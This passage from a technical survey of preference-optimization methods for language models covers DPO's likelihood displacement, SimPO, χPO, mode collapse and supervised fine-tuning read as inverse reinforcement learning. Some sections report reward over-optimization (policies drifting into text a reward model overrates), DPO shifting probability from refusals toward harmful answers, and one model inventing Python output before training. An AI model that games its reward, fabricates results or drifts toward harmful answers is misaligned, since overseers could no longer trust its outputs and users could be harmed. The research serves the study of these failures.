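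Suppose the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" are the single numbers 1, −1 and −2. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by a multiple of the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−2) = 1. If it moves by 1, the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" change by +1, −1 and −2. The table compares this with an update in which each word has a separate score, so "No" gains 0.5, "Never" loses 0.5 and "Yes" does not change.

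| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Average log-ratio under the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Separate scores | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| Shared hidden state | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.35 |

Both updates raise the odds of "No" over "Never" from 8 to about 22, so they reduce the DPO loss equally. The average log-ratio is negative in both cases, as the KL identity implies, but "No" loses probability only when the words share a hidden state. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability never falls when they train on one such pair and hold the hidden state fixed.

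For longer responses, they derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. It is calculated by summing the hidden states along each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512. Preferred responses became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores and much less likely in the groups with the highest. Edit distance, which counts changes in wording, did not predict this drop in likelihood. This may be why GPT-4's rewritten pairs could help training despite their similar wording. Response length accounts for part of the CHES result, since high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response.

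### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations are compatible, and many observations fit both. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), the KL argument implies that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. The low-CHES groups show that the decrease is not inevitable. They also favor the displacement account, because the KL identity does not explain why the direction of change would depend on how similar the two responses are.

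Experiments without prior fine-tuning give mixed evidence. Rafailov and colleagues saw no clear fall, as the KL argument suggests. But Razin and colleagues still found large drops, including one from 0.99 to nearly zero, when they repeated the one-prompt experiment on base models. Fine-tuning on preferred responses can therefore contribute to the fall but isn't necessary for it.

The source of the responses matters too. Suppose both responses in each pair are fresh samples from the reference, and after training the average log-ratio of preferred responses exceeds that of rejected ones by m. The identity fixes the average over both groups, so the average for preferred responses is

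m/2 − KL(π_ref‖π).

It is negative only if the KL divergence is more than half the gap. If other models wrote the responses, this does not follow from the identity.

Razin and colleagues used both kinds of data to train models to refuse unsafe requests. After training on pairs sampled from the model itself, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of those pairs, both responses were refusals. The second dataset paired a refusal with a harmful answer, both written by other models and labeled by people. Training on it made preferred responses more likely, and refusal rates did not drop. This contrast fits both explanations, and the researchers also used a lower learning rate for the second dataset.

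Filtering the first dataset gives a clearer test, because the source of the responses and the learning rate stay the same. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores (about 18 of 370), refusal rates rose. The model also received much less training, which could explain a smaller drop in refusal rates but not a rise.

The KL identity also does not show where the lost probability goes. In the unfiltered runs, probability moved from refusals to harmful answers, although the labels ranked refusals higher. A soft-optimal policy for a reward with that ranking would refuse more often than the reference. The log-ratios of these trained models are therefore not soft advantages for the reward behind the labels.

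## Training without the reference model, 2024 to 2025

DPO, like RLHF, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and measures every change against it. Several methods from 2024 drop the reference, which lets us find out what it contributes.

### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability of a response's tokens. If |y| is the number of tokens, the implicit reward is (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x), and the loss for a pair is

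−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ).

The target margin γ is the positive amount by which the preferred response should lead. Suppose the preferred response has ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the rejected one has five, each with probability 0.4. The total log-probabilities are −6.93 and −4.58, which puts the preferred response behind only because it is longer. The averages are −0.69 and −0.92, so the preferred response leads by 0.45 when the difference is multiplied by β = 2. This lead is smaller than a target margin of γ = 1, and the loss is 1.01.

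Dropping the reference model saves computation, but Meng and colleagues were also motivated by a mismatch in DPO. After DPO training, almost half of the training pairs that the log-ratios ranked correctly had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one. A soft-optimal policy can show a similar mismatch, as in the three-response example at β = 1. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for total probabilities: the preferred response is no more probable than the rejected one if log(π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)) is at least the reward gap divided by β. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure of DPO, but the KL-regularized objective has the same optimum.

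The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The base models had only supervised fine-tuning before preference training. For the instruct models, the researchers built new preference pairs from each model's own responses, ranked by a separate reward model.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
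| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

SimPO scored 1.2 to 7.5 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions. In September 2024, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes.

Dropping the reference model doesn't explain these gains by itself. The Mistral base model trained with SimPO but without length normalization scored 11.9, below DPO, and produced long, repetitive text. With length normalization but no margin, it scored 16.8.

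### Back to the uniform prior

SimPO was introduced as a practical method without an underlying reinforcement learning objective. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derived one by repeating DPO's derivation with an entropy bonus α H(π) in place of the KL penalty. The reward then equals α log π*(y) plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. For complete responses, this gives the preference model of contrastive preference learning. They then set α = β/|y| and subtracted γ to obtain SimPO.

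Strictly, a temperature that varies with the response needs its own derivation. Maximizing E[r(y) − (β/|y|) log π(y)] gives

r(y) = (β/|y|) log π(y) + β/|y| + constant,

and the middle term doesn't cancel when the two responses differ in length. It hardly matters in practice. At β = 2, responses of 100 and 200 tokens differ by only 0.01 in this term. The formula also explains why SimPO's usual β of 2 to 2.5 looks so large beside DPO's 0.1: for a response of 200 tokens, the temperature on its total log-probability is about 0.01.

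SimPO's margin, γ, is harder to fit into the theory. With γ = 1, two responses with equal scores each have a 27% chance of being preferred under the model, though the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If people choose the better response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 1, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.65. SimPO's scores therefore exaggerate reward differences, even with perfect data.

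Apart from the margin, the derivation assumes the same uniform prior as early inverse reinforcement learning. That prior does nothing to make text fluent, as the vocabulary calculation showed, yet SimPO models still write fluently.

### The online experiments

If SimPO solves a maximum entropy problem, reinforcement learning on the same objective might work too. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sampled response with the average of the others for the same prompt. They tried two versions of the learned reward. One subtracted β times the log-ratio, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other subtracted (β/|y|) log π(y|x), which gives the length-normalized entropy bonus. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

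| Model | Regularizer | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Win rate of about 50–55% when well tuned |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimized at every coefficient |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Reasonably strong, but about 50% even with the coefficient at 0 |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Severe over-optimization, never better than the starting model |

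The 1B model started from a win rate of 30–35%, so slow training without a reference model improved it. The improvement can't be attributed to the entropy bonus, because training with no regularizer did about as well. For the 2.8B model, the entropy runs failed even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty.

With a well-tuned KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew at first and then almost leveled off, whereas with the entropy bonus it kept rising almost linearly. The 1B and 2.8B entropy runs ended at nearly the same divergence, but only the 2.8B model collapsed, so there is no single safe level of divergence. The divergence between successive policies also kept growing in the entropy runs, including the good ones, but stayed stable in the KL runs, even in one that over-optimized because its penalty was too weak.

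Çağatan and Akgün tried two remedies. They tightened the limit on each policy update from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the 2.8B model still over-optimized. They also reversed the sign of the entropy term to penalize variety, which kept the 1B model stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with a win rate competitive with the KL runs at a coefficient of 0.05. No setting they tried gave the 2.8B model a stable improvement.

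They conclude that entropy regularization fails to prevent reward hacking and may make it worse. The first claim is well supported. The evidence for the second is mostly that the entropy bonus rose in the runs that failed, but it would rise once a policy drifted into strange text, whether or not the bonus caused the drift. Dividing by length also makes the bonus small. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the average entropy per token can't exceed about 10.8 nats, so at a coefficient of 0.01 the bonus is only 0.11 even for random text, and such runs are close to having no regularizer.

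The comparison with KL also changes more than the prior, because the researchers didn't divide the KL penalty by length. A length-normalized KL run would show how much of KL's success came from the reference model and how much from a stronger penalty. The researchers ran more than 40 configurations, on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but used only one random seed for each.

### What can stand in for a reference

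Several factors that don't appear in the loss help keep an offline run close to its starting model. It starts from a fluent model, takes small steps and usually stops after one pass through the data. The data also limit what it can learn to exploit. In an online run, the policy may produce a bad response that the reward model overrates, and training then makes that response more likely. An offline run never scores the policy's new responses, so it has no such feedback loop. As with DPO, its updates also shrink as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows.

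Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. They credit a small learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of pretrained models with preventing this in practice. They found that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small, but they measured it on preferred responses from a held-out set, which would miss drift toward text unlike those responses.

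Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed margin replaces the reference model. DPO's loss contains the term β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), which works like a margin set separately for each pair. If this term were the same for every pair, one fixed number could replace it. They tracked the log-ratio in this term during DPO training, and it stayed within a fairly narrow range. But they plotted batch averages, which would look steady even if the log-ratio varied widely between pairs, and a fixed margin leaves out that variation.

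Their other offline experiment suggests that the learning rate matters more. They trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on the summaries at 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO. Every run over-optimized, whatever its margin, and larger margins made the over-optimization worse. SimPO did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Learning rate can't be the only factor, since one of the successful Llama 3 runs used a higher rate for SimPO than for DPO. Still, SimPO's offline and online results differ less than they first appear to, because SimPO also fails offline when a weak model is trained at too high a learning rate.

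### Over-optimization with a reference

A reference model may still not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimized against the second one. This let them measure true quality as easily as learned reward. For reinforcement learning, gold reward followed the curve d(a − b log d), which rises, peaks and then falls. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants.

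DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is zero once the preferred summary leads the rejected one by a fixed margin. As the KL divergence grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. With small β, most 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. Small models declined most, while IPO at 6.9B showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

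Response length explained part of the problem. The smallest model's implicit rewards tracked length much more closely than the larger models' did. But correcting for length did not remove the hump.

Rafailov and colleagues blame gaps in the data. As we saw with DPO, the loss does not determine the probability of responses that were never compared. They demonstrated this by training a small recurrent network, which chose among three actions at each step, on a single preference. Under all three losses, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and probability moved to sequences outside the data.

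This is evidence against the way DPO anchors the policy to the reference model. RLHF's KL penalty on generated text is a stronger safeguard, but it also depends on the coefficient, as the over-optimized KL run above shows.

### A penalty that grows faster

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is the wrong measure. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from 0.0001 to 0.5 and scales down the rest. The KL divergence is only 3.9, because it depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref. The average of the ratio under the new policy, E[π/π_ref], is about 2,500.

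That average matters because the preference data come from the reference. A response with probability 0.0001 will hardly ever appear in them, so its learned reward is little more than a guess. Huang and colleagues prove that a reward model's error can be larger on the policy's responses than on the reference's by a factor of roughly the square root of this average, which is 50 here.

The chi-squared divergence is this average minus one, divided by two. Their method, χPO, penalizes it together with the KL divergence. In the DPO loss, it replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref, and caps the resulting difference between the two responses. The logarithm is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to zero, and the reward then can't be recovered from the policy. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor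 of about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,026.

The paper's main example has a safe response, two rare ones and a remainder. The learner knows that one rare response is excellent and the other worthless, but not which is which. With ten comparisons, we calculate about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrong.

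| | Safe | Rare, good | Rare, bad | Rest | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.937 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.002 | 0.259 | 0.016 | 0.364 |

Both policies use the same wrong reward, but χPO still beats the reference. A larger β would fix DPO's failure here, since at β = 0.5 its true expected reward is 0.335. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result, that as data accumulate, χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, and they construct cases in which no β gives DPO a comparable guarantee. However, the best β for χPO depends on quantities nobody knows in advance.

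The practical benefit of χPO is less certain. Çağatan and Akgün say they could not reproduce the reported result that χPO still performs well after several passes through the data, while DPO's performance collapses after one.

### When the target is narrow

Even if the reward is perfect and training reaches the soft-optimal policy exactly, the reference model can still cause problems. Suppose a geometry problem has two correct solutions, one algebraic and one that uses a drawn figure. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.003, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.697. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0.

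At β = 1 the optimal probabilities of the two solutions are 0.536 and 0.005. At β = 0.1 they are 0.990 and 0.010, so training has removed the errors, and smaller values of β change almost nothing. Because the two solutions have equal rewards, their odds stay at the reference model's 100 to 1 for every β, and the second solution never gets above 1%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy under KL regularization gives every action some probability if the reference does. The paper presents this as a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, the loss of all but a few kinds of output. In the example, every action has some probability, but ten samples would include the second solution less than 10% of the time.

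Researchers disagree about the cause of collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the divergence. Minimizing KL(π‖π*) lets a policy settle on part of its target, so the paper approximates KL(π*‖π) instead. But in the example, a policy that matched its target exactly would still favor algebra 100 to 1, whichever direction was used. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. That explanation fits cases where rewards differ slightly and β is small, but not the optimum in the example, where both solutions have the same reward and the preference for algebra comes entirely from the reference.

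GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the target in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum if the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the log of their reference odds. In the example at β = 0.1, adding this difference (0.1 × log 100, or 0.46) to the reward for the drawn solution gives each solution a probability of almost exactly one half. Their method, MARA, adjusts rewards this way only for responses that are already good, so the reference still shapes the policy for the rest. In their experiments, it increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. An entropy bonus would also treat the two solutions equally, but it would lose the information in the reference about all other responses.

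## Supervised fine-tuning read as inverse reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning began with demonstrations in the form of taxi drivers' recorded routes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains language models on demonstrations and needs no comparisons or scores. From 2024, several research groups treated SFT as inverse reinforcement learning and tried to use the reward it implies.

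### From demonstrations to next-token likelihood

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, showed that for text, IQ-Learn, the imitation method behind the token-level derivation of DPO, can reduce to SFT. With β = 1 and a weight of one on every token, its objective is

J(Q) = E[Σ (Q(s,a) − V(s')) − V(s₀)],

averaged over the demonstrations. This is the reward that Q implies for the demonstrated tokens, minus the soft value of the prompt. Li, Vu and colleagues assume a linear regularizer, which removes IQ-Learn's usual limit on the size of the rewards. Adding and subtracting V(s) at each token then gives

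Σ (Q(s,a) − V(s')) − V(s₀)

= Σ (Q(s,a) − V(s)) + Σ (V(s) − V(s')) − V(s₀)

= Σ log π(a|s) + V(s₀) − V(s₀)

= Σ log π(a|s).

The intermediate values cancel, and the value after the last token is zero. This leaves the log-probability of the demonstrated tokens, which SFT maximizes. With a discount, the same steps would give later tokens less weight.

SFT is therefore maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a uniform prior over tokens. Ziebart and colleagues also fitted their taxi model by maximum likelihood, but their reward had only 22 weights, shared by all trips, so the model could fail to fit the data. A language model is far less constrained because its logits can take almost any values.

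The prior is also a choice. If we repeat the derivation with a fixed reference policy, we get Σ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), which differs from the SFT objective only by a constant. The same training run is therefore inverse reinforcement learning for every prior, but each prior gives a different reward, and the demonstrations can't determine which prior is right. Suppose one word has probability 0.6 both halfway through fine-tuning and at the end, while another rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If we leave out the state values, a uniform prior gives the two words rewards of −0.51 and −1.20, so the first has the higher reward. With the halfway model as the prior, the rewards are 0 and 0.41, so the second does.

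### A reward for every policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general result that limits what we can conclude from such a reward. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its soft value. For text, with β = 1 and no discount, that reward is

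r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − v(s'),

where v is zero at the end of the text. They also give an intuitive count. If a state has k possible actions, the reward consists of k numbers, but the policy supplies only k − 1, because its probabilities must add up to one. The missing number is the value of the state.

Any SFT model is optimal for some reward, even one fine-tuned on gibberish, so we learn nothing about a model from the fact that such a reward exists. For a complete response, the intermediate values cancel and the total reward is log π(y|x) + v(x), so the reward ranks responses to the same prompt by their probability under the model. A mistake that is common in the demonstrations can therefore earn more reward than a correct but rarer wording.

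A convention can make the token rewards unique. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects the compatible reward with the smallest mean square on the expert's behavior. This gives researchers a definite quantity to estimate, but no new evidence about the expert's aims. Such evidence can come from behavior in a second environment, as in the economists' models of choice, or under a second discount factor, as Cao and colleagues proved. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to several experts who share a reward. Text generation has no second environment of this kind, because appending a token always has the same result.

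A recovered reward is informative when it predicts facts that we did not use to construct it. For example, it could rank responses to new prompts correctly, improve a different model trained on it, or agree with people who judge the responses independently. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to models that RLHF had made less toxic. In the best case, the recovered rewards predicted human preferences with 85% accuracy. This is agreement with independent judgments, although the models' training already reflected preferences about toxicity.

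### Adding a temporal-difference term

Wulfmeier and colleagues kept a regularizer on the reward. Leaving out the discount, their loss for each demonstrated token is

−log π(a|s) + λ (log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s'))².

When λ = 0, this is SFT. The expression in parentheses is the token's reward, so the extra term penalizes large positive or negative rewards. It is called a temporal-difference term because it compares successive states' values, which are calculated from the model's logits.

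In principle, the term might have no effect on the policy. If each prompt has a single demonstration, a fully flexible network can reduce the penalty to zero by shifting the level of its logits, without changing any probability. Any effect then depends on how a real network shares parameters between texts.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and school mathematics problems, and a small PaLM 2 model on Reddit summaries, mathematics and 285 million examples of English-to-German translation. The new loss gave small improvements in quality and larger ones in diversity, measured by how much a model's responses overlapped with one another. In translation, the test BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 32.3 to 34.6 at the λ that did best on development data. On the smallest set of news summaries, SFT overfitted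 and lost quality as training continued. The new loss did not, and it was more robust than an entropy bonus.

These results came from training on fixed demonstrations. Updates took 4% to 44% longer than SFT on the three T5 models. Adding the model's own responses to the training data made its output more diverse but barely improved its accuracy in mathematics. In a toy problem, such online data helped much more when an agent could return to its path after a mistake. A language model cannot delete a token it has written, which may explain the small gain.

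To check the recovered rewards directly, the researchers also sampled responses to the validation prompts and measured the rank correlation between the responses' total rewards and their task scores. For a model trained partly on its own responses, the correlation was 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, 0.43 with BLEU and 0.17 with correctness in mathematics. For SFT, every correlation was between −0.05 and 0.04.

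This is evidence that the reward carries over to new prompts and agrees with outside measures, at least for summaries and translations. But those measures count words shared with a reference text, so they test similarity to demonstrations more than human judgments of quality. The comparison may also underrate SFT, because it pools responses to different prompts, and each total reward includes the value of its prompt, which SFT leaves undetermined. A model could rank the responses to each prompt well and still show no correlation across prompts.

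### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues used the reward from SFT to train the model further. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset with many responses written by language models, and saved a checkpoint halfway through. The reward for each token was

log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

The paper's method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, starts from the SFT model, generates responses to the same prompts, and reinforces each token according to the sum of the rewards from that token onward. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4o and averaged here over three prompt sets, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA. SPIN and GSIL are earlier methods that combine demonstrations with the model's own responses. The "end only" column shows results for a variant that uses the same reward but assigns all of it to the last token.

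| Model | SPIN | GSIL | End only | Dense-Path REINFORCE | log π_SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 61.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.8 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 45.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.4 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.3 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 49.2 |

Scores on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, rose by 0.2 to 0.5 over SFT.

The last column matters most for the theory. With a uniform prior, the derivation gives log π_SFT as the reward, up to shaping, and models trained on that reward did worse than the SFT models in 11 of 12 comparisons. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model can often get a higher total reward by stopping early.

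Subtracting the halfway checkpoint changes the prior as well as the length incentive. The log-ratio is high for tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning, and training on it pushes the model further in the same direction. This may well help, but the equivalence between SFT and IQ-Learn doesn't explain why the halfway checkpoint should be the right prior. The researchers chose it because it worked best among the checkpoints they tried.

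The paper says that the subtraction cancels the length bias, but the subtraction may reverse the bias instead. When the SFT model writes the text, the average reward for the next token is the KL divergence between the two checkpoints, which is never negative, so longer responses tend to get more reward. Language model judges also often favor long answers, and the win rates are not corrected for length, so it is hard to know how much of the gain reflects better content.

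Two theoretical guarantees add little support. One bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex regularizer, and the equivalence with SFT requires a linear one. The other shows that a gain of m in the recovered reward also improves the true reward if no token's reward is wrong by more than m/(2H), where H is the maximum length. The experiments allow 1,024 tokens, so this guarantee covers a gain of 10 only if every token's reward is accurate to within about 0.005.

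The results are indirect evidence about the reward itself. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' responses to new prompts, but it did not check whether the reward ranked responses correctly. The policies also started from the same SFT model that supplied the reward, so the experiments did not test transfer. The closest thing to a direct check is a single arithmetic answer in which the researchers changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2. The reward was low on the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. As with the planted errors in DPO summaries, one example can't show whether the reward reflects correctness or only how likely the tokens are.

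### Rewards taken from logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. Like Rafailov and colleagues, they treat the logits as a soft Q-function, then compute token rewards from it without further training. They call the result the endogenous reward and the method EndoRM.

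EndoRM was tested on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. The table compares EndoRM with two trained reward models and a generative verifier, which prompts the same language model to say whether a response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

| | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
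| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

EndoRM matched the trained models overall because of its large lead in chat. It trailed them in mathematics and code, where a likely answer can easily be wrong. On another benchmark, which covers a wide range of user preferences, it averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best alternative that needed no training.

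These tests compare the reward with independent judgments on new responses. However, EndoRM took its logits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers had already trained on preferences as well as demonstrations. The result therefore can't show that next-token prediction alone produces such a reward. A test on the pretrained version would be more informative.

The scores also depart from the theory. On RM-Bench, Li, Xu and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.93 per token, down to a minimum weight of 0.03 at about the 50th token. They used a factor of 0.95 and no minimum for the other main experiments. With unequal weights, the values of intermediate states no longer cancel, so the score depends on a constant in each state's logits that next-token training does not determine. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect this constant to contain information about quality,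 though it might in practice. Comparing the weighted score with the plain log-probability would help show whether it does. Dense-Path REINFORCE had its highest win rates with no discount.

A system prompt can change which responses the reward scores highly. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model instructions for academic, business, literary or entertainment responses, each version was the most accurate on its own field. On academic data, the academic version chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 30% for the entertainment version. This is useful for adapting a scorer to different users. It is also what we would expect from log-probabilities, because a model told to write like an academic assigns a higher probability to academic text.

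### Can a model improve on its own reward?

Li, Xu and colleagues also claim to prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves on SFT. They assume that the demonstrations come from an expert who is soft-optimal for the true reward. Let ε be the largest error in the SFT model's log-probability for any token in any context, and H the length of a response. They bound the shortfall in true reward relative to the expert by a multiple of H²ε for the SFT model, and by a multiple of Hε after reinforcement learning.

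Comparing two upper bounds does not show that the second policy is better. The theorem also assumes that the expert maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus, but it compares policies by reward alone. If the bonus is included, the shortfall identity gives the SFT model a shortfall of β KL(π_SFT‖π_expert), which is at most βHε and so already grows at most linearly with length.

The SFT model is soft-optimal for the reward taken from its own logits, so reinforcement learning with the same entropy bonus would leave it unchanged. Li, Xu and colleagues use this kind of argument to explain why a second round would not improve the model, but with the bonus, the argument also applies to the first round. Their theorem avoids this by dropping the bonus. The optimal policy then always produces the single most likely response.

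A KL penalty toward the starting model leads to a less extreme version of the same policy. Since the total reward is log π_SFT(y) plus a constant, the soft-optimal formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y)^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 1, the probabilities are squared and renormalized, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Li, Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01, which raises the exponent from 2 to 101, although their discount changes the exact optimum. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise finds that rewarding a response's own probability makes already likely responses more likely.

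Training a model on its own reward can still help when its most likely answers are better than its average ones. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In one example, the model failed to solve a problem before training, writing Python code and inventing its output, but gave a short, clear solution afterwards. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such improvement as computational rather than statistical, because good answers become easier to sample without new information about which answers are good. Sampling from the original model at a lower temperature also favors likely text, so it would be a natural comparison. Li, Xu and colleagues propose using one model's reward to train another, which would test whether the reward transfers, but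 their experiment used the same model for both roles.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, object that the endogenous reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it is logically sound. They report that, with Qwen2.5-72B, EndoRM raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.2% to 53.9%, and their own method reached 65.2%. Their method adds a correction that compares the model with a consensus of its own solutions that pass a final check. The correction has the form of potential-based shaping, so it cannot change which policy is optimal, though it may speed up learning. A separate part of the loss pulls the model's logits toward the consensus, which depends on the final check for information about correctness that likelihood alone does not supply. *rePIRL* also moves away from reading rewards directly off the logits, using inverse reinforcement learning to train a separate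 model that scores the steps of a solution.

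## How well implicit rewards rank new responses, 2024 to 2026

Once DPO has trained a policy, β times the policy's log-ratio gives a score for any response, including responses to prompts outside the training data. RLHF gets such scores from an explicit reward model, usually the same kind of language model with an added linear layer that maps the last token's hidden state to a number. Researchers can train both from the same starting model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so that only the calculation of the score differs. They then measure each one's accuracy, which is the share of new pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher, compared with 50% for guessing.

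### The gap reported in 2024

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On new pairs from the training dataset, implicit rewards were 76.7% accurate and explicit rewards 76.6%, averaged here over the nine combinations of language model and training dataset. On the other datasets, the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the tests. Lin and colleagues report an average shortfall of 3% for implicit rewards and a maximum of 7%.

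Implicit rewards did better than explicit ones in some tests when the researchers trained the smallest model on Chatbot Arena conversations. They scored about one point higher on two of the five other datasets, and 60.1% against 56.3% on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs. The two kinds of model differed in training as well as in scoring formula. The researchers tuned each separately, giving the implicit models two passes through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the explicit models one pass at 5 × 10⁻⁶.

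The gap affected later training too. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards and to 11.1% with implicit ones.

### Ranking without generating

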